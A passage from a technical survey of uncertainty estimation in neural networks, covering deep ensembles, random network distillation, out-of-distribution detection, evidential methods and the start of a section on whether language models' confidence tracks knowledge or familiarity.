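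Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found something similar in classification. Their two classes were clusters around (−2, −2) and (2, 2). A GP was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters, while a small network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. They read this as a failure of the network. But if the true boundary is a line between the clusters, a point far behind one of them is easy to classify and the network's confidence there is justified, and we can't tell from two clusters of labelled points whether the boundary is such a line.

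Liu and colleagues also state that GPs always give high uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, but their theorem covers only inputs that are dissimilar to the training data under the kernel. They concede that a kernel that overestimates similarity will miss some unfamiliar inputs.

### Generalising well and staying uncertain

D'Angelo and Henning use a thought experiment to explain why Bayesian inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, *g* and *h*, which differ at every input, and the data come from *g* on a limited region. A few observations are enough to identify *g*, so the model's epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, even far outside that region. In Young's hidden bit example, by contrast, a million labels at one input gave no information about the other.

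A network allows many functions, but these may still agree far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation often comes from narrowing the set of functions, which also removes disagreement there. To illustrate, they fitted a periodic function with a squared exponential kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel raised the log marginal likelihood from −27.6 to −23.5 and lowered the mean squared test error from 0.029 to 0.014, though the error ranges overlap. Its uncertainty also stayed low far outside the data, so it no longer indicated where the samples lay. They conclude that there may be a trade-off between generalising well and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

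The trade-off exists if the uncertainty estimate has to serve as a novelty score. If the goal is to measure how well the data determine the function, the periodic model does better on both counts, provided the function is periodic. The example is therefore a good argument against using one number for both purposes, but a weaker one against informative priors.

### Why the members of an ensemble disagree

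Few people run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on large networks. A deep ensemble takes much less computation, since it only requires repeating ordinary training from different random starts. This raises the question of what the spread of its predictions measures.

Young answers this question exactly for linear regression with more weights than training examples. The prediction for an input *x* is *x*·*w*, where *w* is a list of *d* weights. The *n* < *d* training inputs are the rows of a matrix *X*, and their targets *y* are noiseless. Each ensemble member starts from random weights *w*₀ with standard deviation α and follows the gradient of the squared error until it fits the data.

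The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore change *w* only within the span of those inputs, meaning the directions that some combination of them can produce. Within the span, there is exactly one way to fit the targets, so all the members end up with the same component. Outside it, nothing moves, and each member keeps its random starting component. If *P* stands for the projection onto the directions outside the span, the final weights are

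$$w_\infty = P w_0 + X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$$

The second term is the same for every member and contributes nothing to the disagreement. The variance of the predictions at a new input *x*\* is

$$\alpha^2 \,\|P x_*\|^2$$

The variance of the members' predictions at a query is α², the squared initialisation scale, times the squared length of the part of the query that lies outside the span of the training inputs. It does not depend on the targets. With a single training input at (1, 1), for example, the members make identical predictions at (10, 10). At (0.5, −0.5) their standard deviation is 0.71α, which is 0.07 if α is 0.1 and 7.1 if α is 10.

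If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ²‖*Px*\*‖². The ensemble's variance has the right pattern across inputs, but its overall scale is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Young checked the formula for the ensemble's variance with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members. Across initialisation scales α from 0.03 to 10, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the correct variance only where α equalled τ.

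Suppose the kettle owner trains such an ensemble on times in minutes and gets a spread of 0.1 minutes at some input. If she converts the times to seconds and trains again with the same α, the spread is 0.1 seconds rather than the equivalent 6 seconds. Rescaling the targets to a standard range before training avoids this, but then the spread in seconds depends on the targets' original range, a single number computed from all of them.

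The derivation assumes a linear model, squared error, noiseless targets and training to convergence without regularisation. The last assumption matters a great deal because weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, shrinks the random component outside the span to zero. The members of the linear ensemble then agree at every input, although the data determine no more of the target function than before.

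### Wide networks and learned features

Infinitely wide networks behave much like the linear model. Under a suitable scaling of the weights, training moves each weight so little that the output is effectively a linear function of the changes. The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how similarly a small change in the weights would affect the outputs at two inputs. In this limit it stays the same throughout training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the trained network as

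$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1} f_0(X)\Big]$$

where *f*₀ is the random function before training, Θ*ₓX* compares the new input with the training inputs, and Θ*XX* compares the training inputs with one another. The first term contains the targets and is the same for every member. The bracket differs between members and contains no targets. It is the starting function minus whatever the corrections at the training inputs remove from it.

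For infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, replacing the targets would shift the ensemble's average prediction but not change the spread of its predictions. This result depends on the kernel staying fixed, which means the network never learns features suited to its task. Practical networks do learn such features, and the targets then affect the spread, even in a tiny model.

Each network in an ensemble predicts *a*(*w*·*x*), where *a* is an output weight and *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂) holds the weights of one hidden unit. All the weights start near zero, with standard deviation α, and the only training input is (1, 0), with target *y*. Training makes *aw*₁ equal *y* and changes *a*² and *w*₁² by equal amounts, so *a* and *w*₁ both reach a size of about √|*y*|. The other weight, *w*₂, keeps its starting value. The prediction at (0, 1) is *aw*₂, so its standard deviation across the ensemble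 is about α√|*y*|. With α = 0.1, that is 0.1 for a target of 1 and 1 for a target of 100.

The larger target has made the hidden unit more influential everywhere, including in a direction with no data. This is hardly a reliable way to learn about the function, because changing the target's units from minutes to seconds should multiply the spread by 60, but here it multiplies it by about 7.7.

In a large network, the targets can also determine which features the network keeps. Two ensembles might train on the same photographs of birds, one to label the species and the other to label the background. If they were then shown an unknown bird in front of a familiar lake, the members of the first ensemble could disagree while those of the second agreed. The earlier check on target values can show whether the targets affect the spread in a particular network.

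### Disagreement that disappears with training

Young's other result concerns predictors trained on many simulated tasks instead of one fixed data set. Such a predictor takes a whole data set as input and returns a forecast. Each training example is a new task, so the predictor learns to forecast well on average over all the tasks the simulator can produce. Some recent models for tabular data, called prior-fitted networks, work this way.

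Young used the noisy version of the hidden bit, in which the label at input 1 equals the bit *J* 90% of the time. Each simulated data set was 12 coin flips from input 0, and the predictor had to forecast the label at input 1. The correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.3681 nats (0.53 bits), regardless of how long training lasts. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks and measured their disagreement as the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. The disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000.

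The reason is that the best forecast is 50%, which averages over the two possible values of *J*. As training continues and the members learn the task, they all approach this forecast and their disagreement vanishes. If the ensemble represented the posterior, half its members would forecast 10% and the other half 90%. Their disagreement would be exactly 0.3681 nats, but each member would be a worse forecaster.

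The trained ensemble's forecast of 50% is still right, but its split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is wrong, because the members' agreement makes all the uncertainty look aleatoric.

Young's proof requires a predictor flexible enough to represent the best forecast, a training objective with only one optimum, and training that reaches it. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on one data set, does not meet the second condition at inputs unlike any in the data. If the training set contained labels only at input 0, the members' forecasts at input 1 would not affect the training loss, so they could continue to differ however long training lasted. Young accepts that such ensembles are closer to the linear case.

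Young concludes from these two cases that disagreement follows the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. The cases prove that disagreement can be far too large or far too small. In the linear case, however, it has exactly the right pattern across inputs, which is most of what a user needs to rank them. Young describes practical ensembles as lying between the two extremes, but the theorems cover only the extremes.

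### Ensembles that sample from the posterior

If the random starts don't represent a prior, one remedy is to make them do so, which in the linear model only requires setting α equal to τ. He and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for deep networks. The starting functions have the covariance of the kernel described at the beginning of this section, while training spreads corrections from one input to another according to the tangent kernel. The posterior variance formula requires the same kernel in both places, but these two are not multiples of each other. A standard ensemble of infinitely wide networks is therefore not a sample from any GP posterior of this kind.

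He and colleagues correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member before training. This function supplies the variance that the member's starting function lacks, so the covariance of their sum equals the tangent kernel. In the infinite-width limit, with squared error, each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior of a GP with that kernel. They also prove that, in this limit, the modified ensemble makes more conservative predictions than the standard one.

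Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) introduced the idea of adding a fixed random function to a trainable network in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network learns the difference between the targets and the fixed function, so it cancels the random function near the data, but elsewhere the random function still affects the prediction. They show that training on noisy copies of the data with a random regulariser gives exact posterior samples in linear regression with Gaussian noise, but acknowledge that the samples are not exact for deep networks.

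*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce et al., 2018) introduced anchored ensembles. Each member of the ensemble draws a complete set of weights, called its anchor, from the prior. Training then penalises distance from the anchor, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises distance from zero. Weights that the data do not constrain end up at their anchor values, so across the ensemble they keep the full spread of the prior.

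The basic scheme gives too little spread for weights that the data partly constrain. Suppose a single weight has a standard normal prior, and one reading measures it with a noise variance of 1. Each anchored member settles halfway between the reading and its anchor, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 across the ensemble instead of the correct 0.71. If each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the reading, with the same noise variance, the standard deviation rises to the correct value. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a study of models for reinforcement learning, notes that Pearce and colleagues' proof of exactness requires two conditions that neural networks only partly satisfy.

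These methods address the complaint about scale by replacing the accidental α with an explicit prior that people can criticise, although the user still has to choose τ or estimate it from data. In the wide limit, they recover a GP posterior with fixed hyperparameters, so the variance still does not depend on the targets.

They also depend on what the prior implies about inputs far from the data. In the regression test described earlier, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the uncertainty from ordinary random networks collapsed between clusters of data. The uncertainty from a plain ensemble of ten networks collapsed there too. Adding a random function helps in such a gap only if the function varies enough within it.

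### A defence from resampling

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ordinary ensembles without giving them a prior. They start from the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample by refitting the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples. They prove that, with enough data, the disagreement among the refitted classifiers approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters.

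Their analysis also gives a formula for that measure in large samples. With two classes and a true probability *p*, it is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where Var(*p̂*) is the variance of the estimated probability. The same variance counts about 25 times as much when the true probability is 99% as when it is 50%. In classification the labels therefore do affect epistemic uncertainty, even in a model with fixed assumptions.

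When the bootstrap refits a neural network, the result depends on the random seed as well as the reweighted data. Jain and Bates split the disagreement between the refitted networks into these two parts and measured both on four tasks, including photographs, skin lesions and news articles. The part due to the data was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seeds. An ordinary ensemble, which varies only the seeds, gave values 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the seed part and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of the bootstrap, an estimator known to be correct.

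This argument has a gap. The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified, that the data can identify its parameters and that the sample is large. Under those conditions, the theorem's estimator, which is the best fit to each reweighted data set, does not depend on a seed. Yet seeds account for most of the disagreement in the experiments, which suggests that these networks are far from the situation the proof describes. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks. Without them, the experiments show that ensembles reproduce most of the bootstrap's disagreement, but they do not show whether either method matches the true epistemic uncertainty.

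The theorem also does not conflict with Young's hidden bit, because it applies only to uncertainty that falls in proportion to 1/*n* as the sample grows.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) gives a similar estimate from only two networks. One has fixed random weights. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the training inputs. The uncertainty estimate at a new input is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. This difference is small near the training inputs, because the predictor was trained there, and usually larger elsewhere.

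RND never uses the real target values, so it is a novelty score by construction. Researchers have used it to steer exploration and detect unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble trained on the real task might contain more information about the function.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that for infinitely wide networks it does not. The linear model shows why. After training, the predictor matches the random network within the span of the training inputs and keeps its own starting weights outside it. If both networks start with scale α, the difference between them outside the span is the difference between two independent random vectors. Its variance at a new input is

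$$2\alpha^2\,\|P x_*\|^2$$

which is twice the variance of the ensemble. Half the squared error of RND therefore equals the ensemble's variance on average. The wide-network proof follows the same steps, with the tangent kernel in place of the span, and assumes that all the networks have the same architecture and train to convergence.

In practice, RND networks have many outputs, and users average the squared errors over them. Zanger and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit the outputs are independent even though they share hidden layers. Half the average squared error over *K* outputs then has the same distribution as the sample variance of *K* + 1 separately trained networks. An ensemble of five networks therefore estimates the variance at any one input with a relative standard deviation of 71%, and reducing that to 10% takes 201 networks or 200 RND outputs.

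Another version of RND uses a specially constructed random network, so that the errors follow a Bayesian posterior exactly in the same limit. This is again a GP posterior, whose spread doesn't depend on the targets, so the method can compute that spread without them.

Even when the equivalence holds, RND can give a low score to an input far from the training data and a high score to a nearby one, because the scores depend on the network's kernel, as in the table above. The equivalence also requires that the networks do not learn features. In practical networks, an ensemble adapts its features to the real task, while the RND predictor adapts its features to a random function, so the two can rank the same inputs differently. In the bird example, RND would give the same scores whether the labels named the species or the background.

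## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong prediction?

A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Engineers still use novelty scores, such as those from random network distillation, to decide when to distrust a model. This works only to the extent that the unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong prediction with CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Its examples cover all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar input and right or wrong prediction.

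| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, misclassified |
| Unfamiliar input | The same cat, heavily brightened, still labelled "cat" | A dinosaur, for which none of the ten labels is correct |

A perfect novelty detector would reject the brightened cat and accept the frog. Both decisions would be wrong if the goal is to catch errors. It is also unclear when an input becomes unfamiliar. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four, with no obvious boundary.

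Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) images on 27 sets of OOD images, using two network architectures. In at least half of the 18 tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. On altered images and adversarial ones (images changed slightly to fool the network), it missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

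The 7% depends on how many of the test images are new. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images is tested on 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It gets 630 of the familiar images wrong and all 10,000 of the new ones, so a perfect novelty detector flags 94% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images come from new classes, the same detector flags about 14%. Most deployed systems are probably closer to the second case.

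*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that if a detector is meant to catch a classifier's errors, researchers should measure how well it does that. In one of its examples, a classifier that tells apes from bears is given images of kinds of ape that were missing from its training data, but "ape" is still the right answer. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual evaluation penalises a detector for giving low confidence scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

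### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns a probability distribution over inputs without using labels, so a low density at a new input can serve as a warning. One kind, the normalising flow, passes an image *x* through a series of invertible steps, *g*, that turn the training images into approximately Gaussian noise. The log density of the image is

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(g(x);\,0,I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

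The first term is the log density of the transformed image under a standard Gaussian. The second corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models, when trained on CIFAR-10, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Other groups reported similar results at about the same time.

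One reason is that an input can have a high density without resembling anything the model would normally produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If these were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, nearly every sample would lie about 55 units from the origin. The uniform grey image at the origin would have a density about e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than a typical sample, but the model would practically never generate it.

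Some researchers therefore check whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues point out that this requires an arbitrary choice of what to measure. The grey image is highly atypical in its distance from the origin, but typical in its average pixel value.

Another reason is that image models learn more about neighbouring pixels than about what a picture shows. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues described this in normalising flows in 2020. Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. After training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures it had never seen. A score based on its reconstruction error therefore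 failed badly at flagging these textures as unfamiliar, although it worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

Even an exact density would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and foreign inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Detection is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correct density for the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean far below 0 makes it fit the familiar inputs badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because larger values then get higher novelty scores.

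The best score would be the ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density, but computing it requires knowing what the foreign inputs will look like. The familiar density alone also depends on the scale used to record the input. If the kettle owner's volumes are spread evenly between half a litre and one litre, they all have the same density. If she records their logarithms instead, one litre has twice the density of half a litre, even though the volumes and the kettle are the same.

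### Mahalanobis distance in a network's features

Many detectors avoid raw pixels and work with features, the numbers that a trained classifier computes just before its final layer. The best-known feature score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018. They run the training images through the network, calculate the mean feature vector μ*c* of each class, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ for the variation of features around their class means. If *e*(*x*) is the feature vector of a new image, its novelty score is

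$$\min_c\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The covariance means that distance is measured relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose the features of cat photographs vary with a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A new image five units from the mean gets a score of 1 if it lies in the first direction, where many cat photographs are that far out, and 100 if it lies in the second.

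Using a Gaussian model of familiar images' features to detect unfamiliar images assumes that the unfamiliar ones stand out in the directions where familiar ones vary little, which is often false. Li and colleagues started with the estimated covariance of features from a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted the familiar features worse but detected new classes better.

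### Feature collapse

A network learns whatever features help it predict the training labels. If it is trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, it might rely on fur and ears. The differences between cats and dogs don't help with that task, so the network may give both animals nearly the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse. If two images have identical features, every score computed from those features is identical too, including the network's output probabilities.

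Li and colleagues trained a network on exactly these three classes. It reached 95% accuracy, but when they showed it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs nearly the same features, can be useful. A network that ignores brightness still labels a brightened photo of a cat correctly because the photo's features barely change. But collapse can hide important differences as well as harmless ones, and we can't tell from the training labels which of the discarded differences will matter later.

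Some researchers prevent collapse by limiting how much a network can shrink distances. Many modern networks use residual layers, which add a correction *r*(*x*) to their input. If the correction never changes by more than *c* times the distance between two inputs, with *c* below 1, the layer's output *h*(*x*) = *x* + *r*(*x*) satisfies

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

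Two different inputs then cannot have the same features. Spectral normalisation is a common way to keep *c* small. It rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch its input in any direction.

The best-known methods differ in what they do with the features. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses them as inputs to an approximate Gaussian process, and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a Gaussian to each class's features. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) measures the distance from an input's features to a learned centre for each class, and it prevents feature collapse with a training penalty instead of spectral normalisation.

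The guarantee is weak in a deep network. With *c* = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance about a thousandfold. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions cannot preserve all distances. The constraint also preserves distances between raw inputs, whether or not those distances matter for the task. Brightening a photograph of a cat can change its pixels more than replacing the cat with a dog in the same pose, so a network that preserves pixel distances may treat the brightened cat as more unfamiliar than the dog.

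### The 2025 critique of OOD detection

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have no simple fix, because training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Feature-based methods detect unusual features, and output-based methods detect uncertainty about which known label to assign. Neither is the same as detecting that an input comes from a different distribution.

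Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features could separate familiar images from foreign ones at best. They trained a linear classifier on features from both, although a real detector would not have the foreign examples. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of related photographs in new classes. The unavoidable error was still above 5% for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. The actual detectors did considerably worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to choose the relevant feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign data set made detection worse on others.

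One test of output-based methods covered 14 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three other data sets as the unfamiliar data. The standard score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the network assigns to any label. A threshold on this score that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Three other output-based scores gave similar results.

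Networks are often seriously wrong to be confident about unfamiliar images. One small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled photographs of dogs as trucks. But some examples show only that confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images, not that the confidence itself is wrong. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks are rightly less confident about these photographs, and their confidence scores separated the photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

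Li and colleagues tested a model that had learned from text in many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, about 95% passed as familiar. The model therefore failed as a novelty detector, but its uncertainty estimates were not necessarily wrong. The task was unchanged, so the model may have been right to stay confident about many of the pairs.

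Li and colleagues also tested epistemic uncertainty. They trained a Bayesian final layer on fixed features to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart. With more training images, uncertainty about the layer's weights shrank, and detection of foreign images worsened to nearly that of an ordinary network. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection. The conclusion is right, but their argument assumes that unlimited familiar data would leave the model certain of its parameters, which is false in cases like Young's hidden bit.

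Several popular remedies did not help much or had drawbacks. In outlier exposure, a network also trains on foreign images and learns to be uncertain about them. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had added distortions. Another remedy adds a "none of the above" class. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters or mice.

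The closest thing to a published reply, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), concerns the tests rather than the theory. It found that one widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data in its supposedly unfamiliar set. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper describes its finding as complementary to the critique and reports independent support for the result about the covariance matrix. Some poor detection scores may therefore come from faulty benchmarks, but such faults would not explain the overlap between the cat and dog features.

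### Evidential methods and the probly benchmark

Evidential methods try to separate ignorance from scatter within a single network. For each class *k*, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ, which cannot be negative. With *K* classes, evidential deep learning (EDL) then calculates

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S=\sum_k \alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k* and *u* is the epistemic uncertainty. With three classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and *u* is 1. With nine units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are the same but *u* falls to 0.1. This is the difference between the unknown Swahili word and the fair coin.

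The right amount of evidence is hard to learn. The label on each training image provides a check on the predicted probabilities, but the data include no target for how much evidence the network should report. For an unfamiliar input, the amount depends on how the network extrapolates. Posterior networks (PostNet) instead derive the evidence from the density of training features near the new input. The estimate is therefore a novelty score in feature space, with the same vulnerability to feature collapse.

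The 2026 benchmark in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, compares 23 methods with an ordinary network on two tasks. In selective prediction, a model abstains on the inputs with the most uncertain predictions, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all abstention rates. In OOD detection, the score is the AUROC. The near OOD sets contain new classes that resemble ImageNet's, and the far sets contain textures and iNaturalist photographs. The table shows some of the ImageNet results. The last row is a credal method, which represents each prediction as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

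| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |

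Methods that did well at selective prediction usually did well at far-OOD detection too, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 across all 24 entries. But there are clear exceptions. The Laplace approximation was one of the better detectors yet was worse than an ordinary network at selective prediction, while the Bayesian neural network was the other way round. The credal method in the table had the best near-OOD score but only matched the ordinary network at selective prediction. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, one kind of ensemble was slightly better than the ordinary network at selective prediction, but its detection scores were at chance (0.502 and 0.498).

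The correlation is hard to interpret because selective prediction scores also depend on a model's accuracy. Deep ensembles make fewer errors than single networks, so they have an advantage even before they abstain on any inputs. Selective prediction also ranks inputs by total uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, whereas OOD detection uses only the epistemic part. This is sensible, since an ambiguous photograph is likely to cause an error even if it resembles the training data, but it means the benchmark doesn't test the same estimate on both tasks.

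EDL and PostNet did worse than the ordinary network in every column, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A related method, the natural posterior network, had a far-OOD score of 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so it usually reported more uncertainty for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Its selective prediction score was also far below every other method's (0.888, compared with 0.993 for the ordinary network), which suggests that its training went badly and that the result may not reflect the method itself. For ImageNet, the benchmark fine-tuned an existing network for 20 epochs, which may not suit methods that depend on special features. But EDL and PostNet also did worse on CIFAR-10, where the networks were trained from scratch.

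Methods that preserve distances had mixed results. DDU beat the ordinary network on both tasks on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was much worse at detecting near-OOD images. SNGP did worse than the ordinary network throughout. So did DUQ on CIFAR-10, but the comparison has no ImageNet results for it.

The benchmark also used the estimates to choose which data to label, perhaps a more direct test of epistemic uncertainty. On one synthetic tabular dataset, a deep ensemble averaged 78.3% accuracy during learning when it chose points by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% when it chose them by total uncertainty. An ordinary network that chose points at random averaged 87.5%. The credal method with the best near-OOD score on ImageNet reached only 48.0% using its epistemic uncertainty. This result does not overturn the image tests, because the data were of a different kind and the network was much smaller,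 but it is a reason not to treat success at OOD detection as proof of a good epistemic estimate.

### What novelty scores are good for

Unlike the other estimates, novelty scores need no labels, so a hospital can calculate them for today's scans, long before anyone knows which diagnoses were right. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the training data, the scores can reveal the change on the first day.

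Novelty scores can also give a warning when the model's own uncertainty cannot. Suppose the kettle owner has the version that switches to lower power above 1.2 litres. Her straight-line model is almost certain about the boiling time for 1.5 litres, but it is wrong. The novelty score is high there because she has no readings near that volume. The score shows that she is relying on an assumption her readings have not tested. It does not show that the line is wrong, since the prediction would be correct with the other version of the kettle.

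Inputs from new classes are a similar case. A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has to give a photograph of a dinosaur one of its ten labels. Even equal probabilities for all ten wrongly imply that one of them is correct. The probabilities can't show that the right class is missing, but a novelty score might detect this.

Park and Blei build this kind of caution into the network. Each layer fits a Gaussian to its own inputs during training and adds more noise to its output when an input is improbable under that Gaussian. In a small regression task with a gap in the data, the uncertainty grew in the gap, while several standard approximations to Bayesian networks kept it low there or gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. The extra uncertainty is a reasonable precaution for someone who doubts the model's assumptions.

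A novelty score does not have to replace the model's confidence. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested systems that accept a prediction only if the input looks familiar and the maximum softmax probability is high enough. Their measure of risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, averaged over different acceptance rates, with every accepted foreign image counted as an error. On CIFAR-100, a data set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, they obtained these results:

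| Rule for accepting a prediction | Risk with near-OOD images | Risk with far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.203 | 0.368 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.340 | 0.465 |
| Confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 0.202 | 0.355 |
| Gram score alone | 0.536 | 0.549 |
| Confidence and Gram score | 0.201 | 0.313 |

Replacing confidence with a novelty score made the system much worse. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise notes that methods designed for OOD detection are generally weaker at catching errors. Adding a novelty score to confidence helped, mostly with far-OOD images. The Gram score, which looks for unusual correlations between features, was the worst method tested on its own but the best addition to confidence for far-OOD images. A score that is poor at detecting ordinary errors can still catch unfamiliar images that confidence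 misses.

These figures overstate the benefit because they use the best pair of thresholds, chosen with the test results already known. Under that method, two scores can never do worse than one. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data and then applied them to handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which is higher when a system accepts many correct predictions and few wrong ones. Out of 100, it was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with a novelty score alone and 26.0 with both. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the combination would have scored 31.9, so most of the possible gain depended on knowing in advance which foreign images would appear.

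## Do language models' confidence signals track knowledge or familiarity?

In the most closely studied language models, confidence signals mainly track whether the model is recalling something it associates with the subject of a question. Models do this more often when the subject is familiar, so the signals partly track familiarity. They indicate much less reliably whether the recalled answer is correct.

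A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It answers a question by predicting one token after another. A hallucination is a fluent but false answer. Familiarity here means how often a name or topic appears in the training text, and knowledge means being able to answer the particular question correctly.

Language models' knowledge and familiarity usually go together. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on factual questions rose with the number of relevant documents in the training text. A signal that only measured familiarity would therefore look like a measure of knowledge in most tests. To distinguish the two, a test needs questions that the model gets wrong about familiar subjects.

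### Features and steering

For each token it reads, a language model holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list, *x*, as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

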